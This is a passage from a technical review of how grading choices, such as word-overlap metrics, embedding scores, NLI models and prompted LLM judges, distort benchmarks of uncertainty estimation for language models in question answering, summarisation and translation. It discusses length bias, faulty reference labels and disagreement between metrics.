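Negation causes the opposite error. Suppose the reference is "Sugar does not make children hyperactive" and a model writes "Sugar does make children hyperactive". All five of the model's words appear in the six-word reference, so F1 is 0.91. The correct answer "No, studies have found no such effect" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. Numbers cause a similar problem, since an answer of "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes", which is enough to pass at a threshold of 0.3.

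The software can also introduce errors. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used code for BLEU, another overlap measure, returns zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than four words, so a one-word answer scores zero even if it matches the reference exactly.

Extra words in an answer don't lower its ROUGE-L recall, so using recall alone gives the *Pride and Prejudice* answer a score of 1. But an answer that listed five different years would also score 1, as long as 1813 was among them.

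### Graders that compare meaning

Embedding graders compare vectors instead of words. BERTScore matches each word in the answer to the most similar word in the reference, and vice versa, then combines the similarities into an F1 score. Sentence-BERT turns each text into a single vector and measures the angle between the two vectors. Both can recognise synonyms, but a text and its negation may have similar vectors.

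AlignScore estimates how well one text supports another, using a smaller language model, RoBERTa, that has been further trained on tasks such as natural language inference, paraphrasing and fact verification. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the proposed answer. Under a common prompt from Farquhar and colleagues' work on semantic entropy, the judge has to say yes or no to whether the proposed answer means the same as the reference answer.

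*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compares seven such graders with human judgement. Four annotators rated each of 450 answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave to questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall. For ROUGE-L F1 and Sentence-BERT, agreement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between datasets. A poorly chosen threshold could give nearly every answer the same grade. AlignScore worked about equally well across a wide range of thresholds.

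*The Illusion of Progress* reports a similar comparison on 200 answers to NQ-Open questions. People agreed with 40% of the "wrong" verdicts from ROUGE-L and 74% of those from a GPT-4o mini judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

On the full dataset, the choice of grader still changed the results. Mistral 7B answered 7.8% of NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge. With five examples of short answers in the prompt, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%. The examples therefore improved the ROUGE-L grade mostly by changing the format of the answers.

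### Length bias shared by the grader and the score

A grader's mistakes do limited harm if they are unrelated to the uncertainty scores. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Santilli and colleagues derive the effect on AUROC, and their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1).

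If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to score 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to score 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5, but the better method still ranks higher.

Grading errors can change the ranking of uncertainty scores when the same property of an answer affects both the grade and the score. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and half of each group are long. As an uncertainty score, length then has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Now suppose a grader marks all 25 long right answers as wrong. Of the 75 answers marked wrong, 50 are long, while all 25 marked right are short. The AUROC of length rises to 0.83. A score that gave one value to every truly right answer and a higher value to every truly wrong one would also get 0.83.

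Several common uncertainty scores depend on answer length, including sequence probability and the versions of semantic entropy that use sequence probability. Word-overlap graders also penalise long answers, so these scores get better results under such graders because both depend on length.

Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight uncertainty methods, four models and four datasets, changing only the grader. They asked the models to answer in a brief but complete sentence, which is longer than most reference answers. As a measure of uncertainty, answer length competed well with real uncertainty methods under word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under AlignScore and the prompted judge. The relative rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained classifiers also shifted sharply. They suggest that length bias may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability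 in an early LM-Polygraph study, which graded outputs by ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

The AUROC figures for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open in *The Illusion of Progress* show how large the effect can be:

| Uncertainty score | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

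Length beats every method under ROUGE-L, while semantic entropy is clearly best under the judge. The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's result, but it divides the difference by the lower figure. Relative to the ROUGE-L result, the drop is 31%. Every AUROC in the paper's tables is at least 0.5, even for scores that hardly work, so the researchers may have chosen the direction of each score after seeing the results.

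Some methods score lower under ROUGE-L than under the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.769 under ROUGE-L and 0.832 under the judge, and perplexity scored 0.733 and 0.789 respectively.

In another experiment, the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no information. After four repetitions, AUROC on NQ-Open under ROUGE-L had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

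Some of the connection between length and errors is real, because wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge graded them. With examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. For Llama the figures were 0.721 and 0.773. A benchmark should include length as a baseline, because a method that cannot beat it is not worth the extra computation.

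Properties other than length can also affect both a model's uncertainty estimate and the grade its answer receives. Rare words may raise the model's uncertainty and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. If a language model assesses its own confidence and also grades the answers, its mistakes in the two tasks may coincide. Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge, but advise checking its grades against human grades on each new task or dataset.

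### What the judge is told to check

A judge's instructions can matter more than its ability. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two standards that researchers often confuse. Under the strict standard, an answer is wrong if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual standard, it is wrong only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. The *Pride and Prejudice* answer passes the factual standard but fails the strict one because the reference, "1813", doesn't mention Jane Austen.

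Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled every answer by the factual standard, looking up claims when the reference was not enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

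If two graders agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.6. The two annotators had a κ of 0.81. The automatic graders agreed with the first annotator as follows:

| Grader | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, fitted threshold | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore, fitted threshold | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| NLI model, strict standard | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
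| GPT-5.4, strict standard | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, factual standard | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict standard | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual standard | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, strict standard | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual standard | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Under the strict instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral's 147 right answers as wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same instruction much less literally. The factual instruction brought the two models' grades close together, but it did not reliably help the much smaller Llama 3 8B, which began to accept many wrong answers.

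The factual prompt was also more detailed, which could have explained the improvement. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a detailed strict prompt and a short factual one for GPT-5-mini. Only the change of standard, not the extra detail, made a detectable difference. In another test, when they removed the added explanations from answers graded under the strict prompt, the share of right answers marked wrong fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

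The best ROUGE-L thresholds in this study were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. Even these thresholds gave only modest agreement, so changing the threshold cannot make ROUGE-L a reliable measure.

The study did not test uncertainty methods, so it does not show how much the instruction would change their rankings. But correct answers with extra details are longer, so a strict judge would probably reintroduce some of the length bias that a judge is supposed to remove.

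How often a judge agrees with human annotators also depends on the instructions the annotators were given. Santilli and colleagues had annotators compare each answer with the reference and told them not to use their own knowledge. Those annotators could accept a false extra detail that didn't contradict the reference, whereas Valjakka and colleagues' annotators would reject it.

### Rankings that depend on the grader

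Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing a favourable grader. They compared 14 uncertainty scores on question-answering datasets and recorded how often each finished in the top three. As a reference, they averaged results over several language-model judges. They then picked the grader and settings that most helped each method.

Perplexity ranked in the top three 12.5% of the time under the reference and 44.4% of the time under the favourable choice. That share rose from 12.5% to 50% for a score based on the least probable token, from 37.5% to 68.8% for the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, and from 31.2% to 56.2% even for answer length. A high ranking under a single grader is therefore weak evidence, especially if the researchers proposing a method also chose the grader.

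Their main remedy for question answering is to use several judges with different models and prompts. The benchmark calculates the AUROC of every uncertainty method separately for each judge and then averages these AUROCs, rather than averaging the judges' verdicts first and calculating one AUROC. Beyond about ten calls per answer, further judging adds little. Judging is fairly cheap because each verdict is only a few tokens long, and the judge calls for all the experiments cost about $40.

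Averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. If every prompt leads the judges to apply the strict standard, adding more judges makes the result more stable but does not remove the bias.

They also propose tests that need no judge. One uses tasks with exact checks, such as running a program or verifying that a text meets stated constraints. Another shuffles some of the words in a CoQA or SQuAD passage and checks whether uncertainty rises with the share of words moved. A third checks whether uncertainty is higher on questions that have no answer. These tests avoid disputes about wording, but a method that detects scrambled text may still miss a fluent factual error.

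Santilli and colleagues found AlignScore among the closest graders to human judgement, but Ielanskyi and colleagues found that it ranked uncertainty methods differently from every other grader they tested. They used the smaller version with its default settings and say that adjustments might bring it closer to the others. The disagreement matters because Vashurin and colleagues used AlignScore for several datasets in their benchmark, including TriviaQA and CoQA.

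### Wrong labels and badly written questions

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong result if the reference answer is wrong. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen popular benchmarks to produce what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a score of 100% should be possible. They had several leading models answer each question, then inspected by hand every question on which at least one model disagreed with the reference. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. This procedure misses any faulty question on which all the models match the reference, so their counts of faulty questions are minimums.

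Of 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 and relabelled one. One of the removed problems begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. They removed only 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, including one that asks about a curve but omits its equations. In three reading-comprehension datasets, they found faults in up to 30% of the examples, often because the reference answers did not cover all the acceptable answers.

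On GSM8K, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2 after cleaning, so about half of the apparent errors were faults in the benchmark. Such faults can seriously distort a test of uncertainty. If every answer marked right is right, but only half of those marked wrong are wrong, the formula above gives a measured AUROC of 0.70 when the true value is 0.90. The formula assumes that the model's confidence is the same for its answers to faulty questions as for its other right answers. If contradictory questions lower the model's confidence, the measured AUROC falls by less.

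After the cleaning, the 24 models still made between 1 and 19 real mistakes each on the 274 remaining GSM8K problems. In a similar problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. Clean labels make such mistakes visible, but an average of about five per model is far too few to compare uncertainty methods.

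TriviaQA has faulty references too. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. For a question about what kodkods, margays and caracals are, the reference is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged copy of "wild cat". For a question about a Canadian-born actor, the accepted answers include names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another question is about who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", but it doesn't give the year. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using disagreement among judges to find and exclude such questions, though this would miss a wrong reference that every judge accepts.

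### Questions with several right answers

Some well-written questions have more than one right answer, but a reference may list only one. This can make an uncertainty method look better than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, all correctly. Fifty have one right answer, which the model always gives. The other 50 have two, and the model gives each half the time. If the reference lists only one of the two, the grader marks about 25 right answers as wrong, all on questions where the model's answers vary.

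All 25 supposed errors come from questions on which the model's answers vary. A score based on disagreement would therefore have an AUROC of 0.83, even though the model made no errors. With complete references, this apparent success would disappear, but the score would still assign high uncertainty to 50 right answers.

MAQA and the datasets built by Tomov and colleagues address this by including several right answers for a question. As described earlier, Tomov and colleagues found nearly random performance on such questions, but this result depends on their estimates of how often each answer should occur. Dai and colleagues point out that when researchers estimate such probabilities from a limited number of human labels, the estimation error can hide small differences between models. The same concern applies to estimates based on counts from text, although estimation error is unlikely to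 explain a fall to nearly random performance.

Vendrow and colleagues instead remove ambiguous questions, which makes the grades more reliable and suits a test of whether a model makes mistakes on clear questions. But real users ask ambiguous questions, so a benchmark without them may overstate how well uncertainty scores work in practice. Keeping ambiguous questions and reporting their results separately, as Goloburda and colleagues do for different sources of uncertainty, shows whether a method detects errors or only questions with several possible answers.

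## Summarisation and long-form text: references, factual claims and results

Journalists wrote the reference summaries in commonly used summarisation datasets to draw readers into an article, and these summaries often contain facts that are not in the article. A benchmark that grades against them can therefore penalise a model for using only facts from the article.

### Where the reference summaries come from

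According to *XL-Sum* (2021), each CNN/Daily Mail reference combines the bullet-point highlights published with the article into one text. For XSum, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017 (*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, 2018). They removed the introductory sentence from each article and used it as the reference summary of the remaining text.

XSum articles average 431 words, with 23-word summaries. CNN articles average 761 words, with 46-word summaries, and Daily Mail articles average 653 words, with 55-word summaries. XSum's reference summaries also reword the article more. About 83% of their two-word sequences do not appear in the article, compared with 54% for both CNN and the Daily Mail.

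As a result, copying from the article works well on Daily Mail but badly on XSum. Narayan and colleagues found that the first four sentences of a Daily Mail article have an average ROUGE-L of 0.37 against the highlights, while the first remaining sentence of an XSum article scores 0.12. The best single sentence from an XSum article, chosen by comparing it with the reference, scores only 0.23.

Models trained on CNN/Daily Mail learn to copy from the article, which keeps their summaries close to its facts. In the human ratings collected for *FEQA* (2020), their summaries were significantly more faithful to the article than those of models trained on XSum. The raters also agreed less often about the XSum summaries, which makes those ratings less certain.

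XSum's best-known fault is that many of its references contain details missing from the articles. Each reference is the article's opening sentence, which is cut from the text to be summarised, and journalists may not repeat the names, dates and places they put there. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three trained annotators check the references for 500 articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article. For example, the reference for an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London gives the year of the election, 2016, which the article never mentions.

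The annotators found details that were not in the article in 73.1% of the references, and details that misrepresented the article in 7.4%. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) describes a 2021 effort to clean XSum by removing the items that a classifier had labelled unfaithful. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several groups could not assume that the references were perfect, so they had people compare summaries with the source documents instead.

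### Agreement with the reference and faithfulness to the article

Suppose an article describes a council's vote to build a bridge, but the price appeared only in the article's first sentence, which is missing. A summary that guesses the price correctly matches the reference better than one that omits it. Nothing in the remaining text supports the guess, so only the summary that omits the price is faithful to the article.

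A grade based on the reference therefore depends partly on what a journalist put in one sentence, which a model cannot learn from the rest of the article. This limits how well any uncertainty score can predict the grade.

Word overlap is also a weak guide to faithfulness. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one older system's summary of the Goldsmith article said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. That summary had a ROUGE-L score of 0.29, above the system's average of 0.24. Across the human-rated summaries, faithfulness correlated only weakly with ROUGE-L (0.16) and BERTScore (0.19). It correlated more strongly (0.43) with an NLI model's estimate of the probability that the article entails the summary.

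A grader for summaries has to check both that a summary is faithful to the source and that it covers the source's main points. Maynez and colleagues point out that a system could score perfectly on entailment by copying the article's first sentence, even if the article is mainly about something else.

A summary can be unfaithful to its source and still be true, since a model may add a correct fact from its training data. This was rare in 2020, when more than 90% of the unsupported material was wrong even for the best system tested. Current models contain far more factual knowledge, so that figure is probably out of date.

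### Results on XSum

Vashurin and colleagues graded XSum summaries by ROUGE-L and AlignScore, both computed against the reference summary. Neither grade measures faithfulness to the article. The table gives the PRR of eight methods, with up to half of the outputs rejected.

| Method | Stable LM 2 12B, ROUGE-L | Stable LM 2 12B, AlignScore | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
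| Sequence probability | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Conditional pointwise mutual information | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SAR | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Degree matrix, NLI entailment | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Lexical similarity, ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

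The methods that compare several samples have only positive values, but most are low. Among the token-probability methods, perplexity helps with one model but hurts with the other. Sequence probability, a strong baseline for short answers, is worse than random rejection for Stable LM under both graders.

Conditional pointwise mutual information has by far the highest value in the table, 0.61, but this falls to 0.04 when AlignScore grades the same summaries. The method compares token probabilities with and without the article, which suits summarisation because the words should come from the source. On TriviaQA, it did worse than random with both models.

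Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the gap between 0.61 and 0.04 may reflect the limitations of ROUGE-L. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the two graders give similar results for Mistral (0.32 and 0.28). How well a method appears to work here depends on the combination of grader and model, and two models are too few to separate the effects.

Mean token entropy has a strongly negative result under AlignScore for both models, so the summaries with the lowest entropy tended to get the worst grades. This might be because a model that repeats itself or copies long passages can assign very high probability to each next token.

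### When nearly every summary scores near zero

The average AlignScore was 0.03 for Stable LM's summaries and 0.07 for Mistral's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With averages this low, even a perfect uncertainty score could add little. Rejecting half of Stable LM's summaries can at most double the average to 0.06, and only if every rejected summary scored exactly 0. Averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 50%, the largest possible gain is about 0.012, so a PRR of 0.30 corresponds to a gain of less than 0.004.

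PRR does not show this because it divides by the gain of a perfect ordering, however small that gain is. An average of 0.03 could mean that 3% of the summaries match the reference and the others fail completely, so a method with a high PRR would be finding the few good ones. But all the summaries could also score between 0.01 and 0.05, and the method would then be ranking differences that no reader would notice.

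A summary can be accurate and still score poorly on AlignScore if it picks different details from those in a 23-word reference, so the low average does not prove that the summaries were bad. Their ROUGE-L averaged 0.21 and 0.23, about the same as the best single sentence from the article. But both systems were base models working without example summaries, so many outputs may have been poor. Reading a few dozen beside their articles would help to settle the question.

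Until then, the XSum figures are weak evidence about whether uncertainty scores can detect bad summaries. They give a stronger reason for benchmarks to report average quality beside every PRR.

### Models that continue the article

On CNN/Daily Mail, Huang and colleagues measured the correlation between uncertainty and the summary's embedding similarity to the reference. A useful uncertainty score should give a negative correlation. Comparing samples with the original output worked best for Phi-3, with a correlation of −0.74. For GPT-3.5, the same method reached only −0.22, on a subset of 100 articles.

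Some of the token-replacement scores correlated with summary quality in the wrong direction. When the software replaced the highest-entropy token and compared the new texts with the original, higher uncertainty went with better summaries for Phi-3 (a correlation of +0.58) and Gemma 2 (+0.31). For Llama 2, the same method gave −0.39.

Huang and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that the likely cause was the outputs mentioned earlier that continued the article instead of summarising it. These got low grades and low uncertainty scores. When a model did write a summary, replacing a token changed the text more, so good outputs got higher uncertainty scores.

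Sampling did not reverse the sign for Phi-3, but it can fail in a similar way. When given a first-person article by a triathlete, Gemma 2 wrote as the triathlete and repeated sentences about not training enough. Its samples were all similar, so the uncertainty was low even though every output was useless.

The opposite error occurred when GPT-3.5 summarised a story about a fire at a park. The reference contains two facts, that there was a fire and that nobody was hurt. All five samples included both, but each added different details, such as who owned the park or what it was for. This variation raised the uncertainty of a correct summary.

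The prompt also affected the correlations. Huang and colleagues had given Llama 2 its standard opening instructions, which tell it to be helpful, respectful and honest. Removing them changed the correlation for average token entropy from −0.11 to −0.53, and for sampling from −0.53 to −0.64. The original run alone would have suggested that token entropy was almost useless for this model.

### Thirty-one ways to grade a summary

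He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, test how much the results depend on the choice of metric. They note that an earlier benchmark of uncertainty in summarisation (Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2023) used only ROUGE. They combine 14 uncertainty methods with 31 metrics for relevance, consistency, coherence, fluency and overall quality. The summaries come from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the older model BART, and the source texts are XSum articles, emails and 100 dialogues.

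The ranking of methods changed with the metric, even between metrics meant to measure the same quality. The table shows PRR for Llama 2's XSum summaries. UniEval is a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and SummaC compares a summary's sentences with the article's.

| Grader | Sequence probability | Mahalanobis distance | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
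| UniEval, consistency | 0.57 | 0.41 | −0.74 |
| SummaC, consistency | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, consistency with the article | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

Sequence probability is excellent when judged by UniEval's consistency grades, while P(True) ranks worse summaries above better ones. P(True) is slightly ahead on the other two consistency grades, but none of the three methods is much use there. The choice of which grades to report can therefore change which method looks best and whether any of them looks useful.

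When He and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the grader, its grades also depended on whether they gave it the article or the reference for comparison. When they gave it both, the reference usually influenced the grades more. It is therefore probably better to leave the reference out when using a prompted judge to assess faithfulness.

Measured against human ratings of the dialogues on seven dimensions, the uncertainty methods struggled to achieve a positive PRR, and some ranked differently than they did under the automatic metrics. He and colleagues still consider automatic metrics worthwhile because they cost less, and recommend using several that do not correlate with each other. With only 100 dialogues, the human results can show that no method works very well but cannot reliably rank the methods.

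Two details of the study are reasons for caution. First, He and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit variety in the outputs. If they also used that setting for the repeated samples, the sampling-based methods had little disagreement to measure. Second, the PRR formula in the paper cannot give a value below −1, but the results include −1.10 for P(True), so the calculation must have differed from the formula. This probably does not affect the main finding, because the reversals between metrics are large.

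XSum is still used. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) proposes a method that draws eight additional samples per prompt, and reports that the method beats its baselines on two question-answering datasets and on XSum. XSum is the paper's only summarisation dataset, so the problems with XSum's references also affect its summarisation result.

### Scoring single claims in biographies

A single score for a long text does not show which statements to check. Vashurin and colleagues therefore also tested scores for individual claims. They had models write biographies of 100 people and measured whether false claims got higher uncertainty scores than true ones. The models had no source article to summarise, so the test measures factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to a document.

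Because the models wrote freely, each biography was unique, and a fixed set of human labels could not be used. The software split each biography into short claims and recorded which tokens belonged to each. Using language-specific prompts, GPT-4 then reasoned about each claim and labelled it supported, unsupported or unknown. The benchmark discards the unknown claims, which never exceeded 8%.

Several methods adapt easily to individual claims. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of only the claim's tokens, and P(True) involves asking the model about one claim at a time. Sampling-based methods do not adapt, because another sampled biography may not mention the fact in question.

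To check GPT-4's labels, three people labelled a random subset of the claims in each language. GPT-4 agreed with them on 98% of 97 English claims and on 89% of the claims in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The three people also agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.85 to 0.90).

Some of the figures from this check are inconsistent. People judged 43 of the 275 Russian claims in the subset (15.6%) to be false. But GPT-4's reported F1 score of 0.80 for finding unsupported claims, combined with its 89% accuracy, would require it to have correctly found at least 57. The Chinese figures have the same problem. GPT-4 also labelled 58.6% of all the Russian claims as unsupported, and sampling error could not explain so large a difference from 15.6%. The English labels look sound, but the Russian and Chinese results need more caution than the 89% accuracy suggests.

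The table shows AUROC for each pairing of model and language.

| Method | English, Mistral 7B | English, Jais 13B | Arabic, Jais 13B | Russian, Vikhr 7B | Chinese, Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 2,499 | 1,100 | 1,031 | 3,104 | 2,703 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sequence probability | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
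| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) performs best in four columns and ties with P(True) in Chinese. It suits biographies because it ignores alternatives that only change the topic, and a biographer could turn to a person's birthplace, education or first job at many points in the text.

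The lead over sequence probability is clear for Mistral in English, at 0.74 against 0.65, and for Jais in Arabic. For Jais in English it is 0.03, no larger than the reported margin of error. The true margins of error may be wider, because the claims in each column come from only 100 biographies, and if a model confuses one person with another, many claims in that biography will be false together.

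With an AUROC of 0.74, CCP also misses many errors. It gives a true claim from the Mistral biographies higher uncertainty than a false one about a quarter of the time. CCP can help a fact-checker decide which claims to check first, but a low uncertainty score does not justify skipping a claim.

Most of the columns differ in model as well as language, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of language. Only Jais generated text in two languages, and CCP did slightly better on its Arabic text than on its English text. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that P(True) did comparatively well in Chinese because of how Yi was fine-tuned, rather than because of the language.

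Claim-level scoring could also be applied to summaries by checking each claim against the article rather than general knowledge. This would avoid XSum's faulty references and catch a false detail in an otherwise good summary. However, it would miss omissions, because a summary can leave out the main event and still contain only true claims.

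## Translation: datasets, quality metrics and results

Translation researchers have compared automatic metrics with human ratings every year since 2008. Even so, the best uncertainty methods under one modern metric differ from those under another, even when both score the same translations.

### The usual test sets

The main translation sets in these studies are French–English from WMT 2014 and German–English from WMT 2019. Both consist of news sentences with human translations. French and German are well-resourced languages, and WMT supplied 40.8 million training pairs for French–English and 34.8 million for German–English. Both sets test translation into English, so they provide little evidence about translation out of English or about languages with less text.

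The test sentences and their references had also been online for years when developers trained most of the models in these studies, so the models may have seen them. A model that has memorised a reference will reproduce it with high token probabilities and get a high grade. This would make sequence probability look better than it would on new text, by an unknown amount.

### BLEU, COMET and human ratings

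BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the reference. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the shares of the translation's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. For a translation of *c* words and a reference of *r* words,

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4),

where *b* is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) if it is shorter.

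BLEU can be higher for a translation that reverses the meaning of the reference than for one that changes only an article. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday". In the translation "The council approved a new bridge on Monday", 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 two-word sequences, 3 of 6 three-word sequences and 1 of 5 four-word sequences match the reference, which gives a BLEU of 0.50. "The council rejected the new bridge on Monday" has the same first three shares, but 2 of its 5 four-word sequences match, so its BLEU is 0.59.

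COMET learns from human ratings instead. A neural network turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, then uses them to predict how a person would rate the translation. The widely used version COMET-22 was trained partly on WMT data from 2017 to 2019, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025). If those data include the 2019 German–English set, COMET-22 was trained on some of the text in the benchmark.

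WMT collects its human ratings in two main ways. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error and record its category and severity. Each minor error generally subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark minor and major errors without categories, then rate the whole translation from 0 to 100. On this scale, 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect.

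### Quality estimation

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation. Several current uncertainty methods come from this field. Vashurin and colleagues credit perplexity, token entropy and lexical similarity to a 2020 paper by Fomicheva and colleagues, *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*. Lexical similarity originally compared several translations of the same sentence.

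Later researchers mostly tested uncertainty methods on tasks other than translation. Ielanskyi and colleagues list 14 studies of uncertainty in text generation. The two from 2020, one of them by Fomicheva and colleagues, used translation. Of the 12 later studies, 11 used question answering and one used fact verification.

Quality estimation is also an alternative to uncertainty scores. CometKiwi, for example, predicts human ratings from the source and the translation alone. A translation service could withhold any output with a low predicted rating, without token probabilities or extra samples. CometKiwi might also catch errors that the translating model repeats with high confidence. However, it must be trained on human ratings, and may work poorly on languages that those ratings don't cover.

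Vashurin and colleagues don't test a trained quality-estimation model such as CometKiwi, so their results don't show whether uncertainty scores work better than such a model. A fair comparison would need an independent metric to grade the translations. COMET-22 would probably favour CometKiwi because the two were trained on the same data.

Results from WMT's own tests of quality estimation are hard to apply to selective prediction, which has to compare translations of different passages. In 2025, large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems. On individual passages, three older metrics that use references took the top places, which Lavie and colleagues call surprising, but that test compares different translations of the same passage. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are highly competitive, but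 this result also concerns the ranking of systems.

WMT (2026) introduced a task that is closer to selective prediction. Participants must label each passage as error-free or not, to identify translations that people can publish without checking. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe a passage as error-free if its ESA rating is at least 85 and annotators marked no errors in it.

WMT scores the labels by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guesses. It is

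(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FP count the passages that the system rightly and wrongly calls error-free, and TN and FN count those that it rightly and wrongly calls faulty. Suppose 40 of 100 passages are error-free, and a system accepts 50 passages, 30 of them rightly. Its coefficient is 0.41, but 20 of the 50 passages it would publish contain errors. Unlike PRR, the coefficient describes a single threshold, and it gives no extra weight to publishing a faulty translation.

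### The reversal between COMET and AlignScore

Vashurin and colleagues score the same translations with both COMET and AlignScore, which estimates how well one text supports another. The table gives PRR for German–English, with up to half of the outputs rejected. The reported margins of error are at most 0.01.

| Method | Stable LM 2 12B, COMET | Stable LM 2 12B, AlignScore | Mistral 7B, COMET | Mistral 7B, AlignScore |
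|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| SAR | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Degree matrix, word overlap | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Degree matrix, NLI entailment | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Eccentricity, word overlap | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
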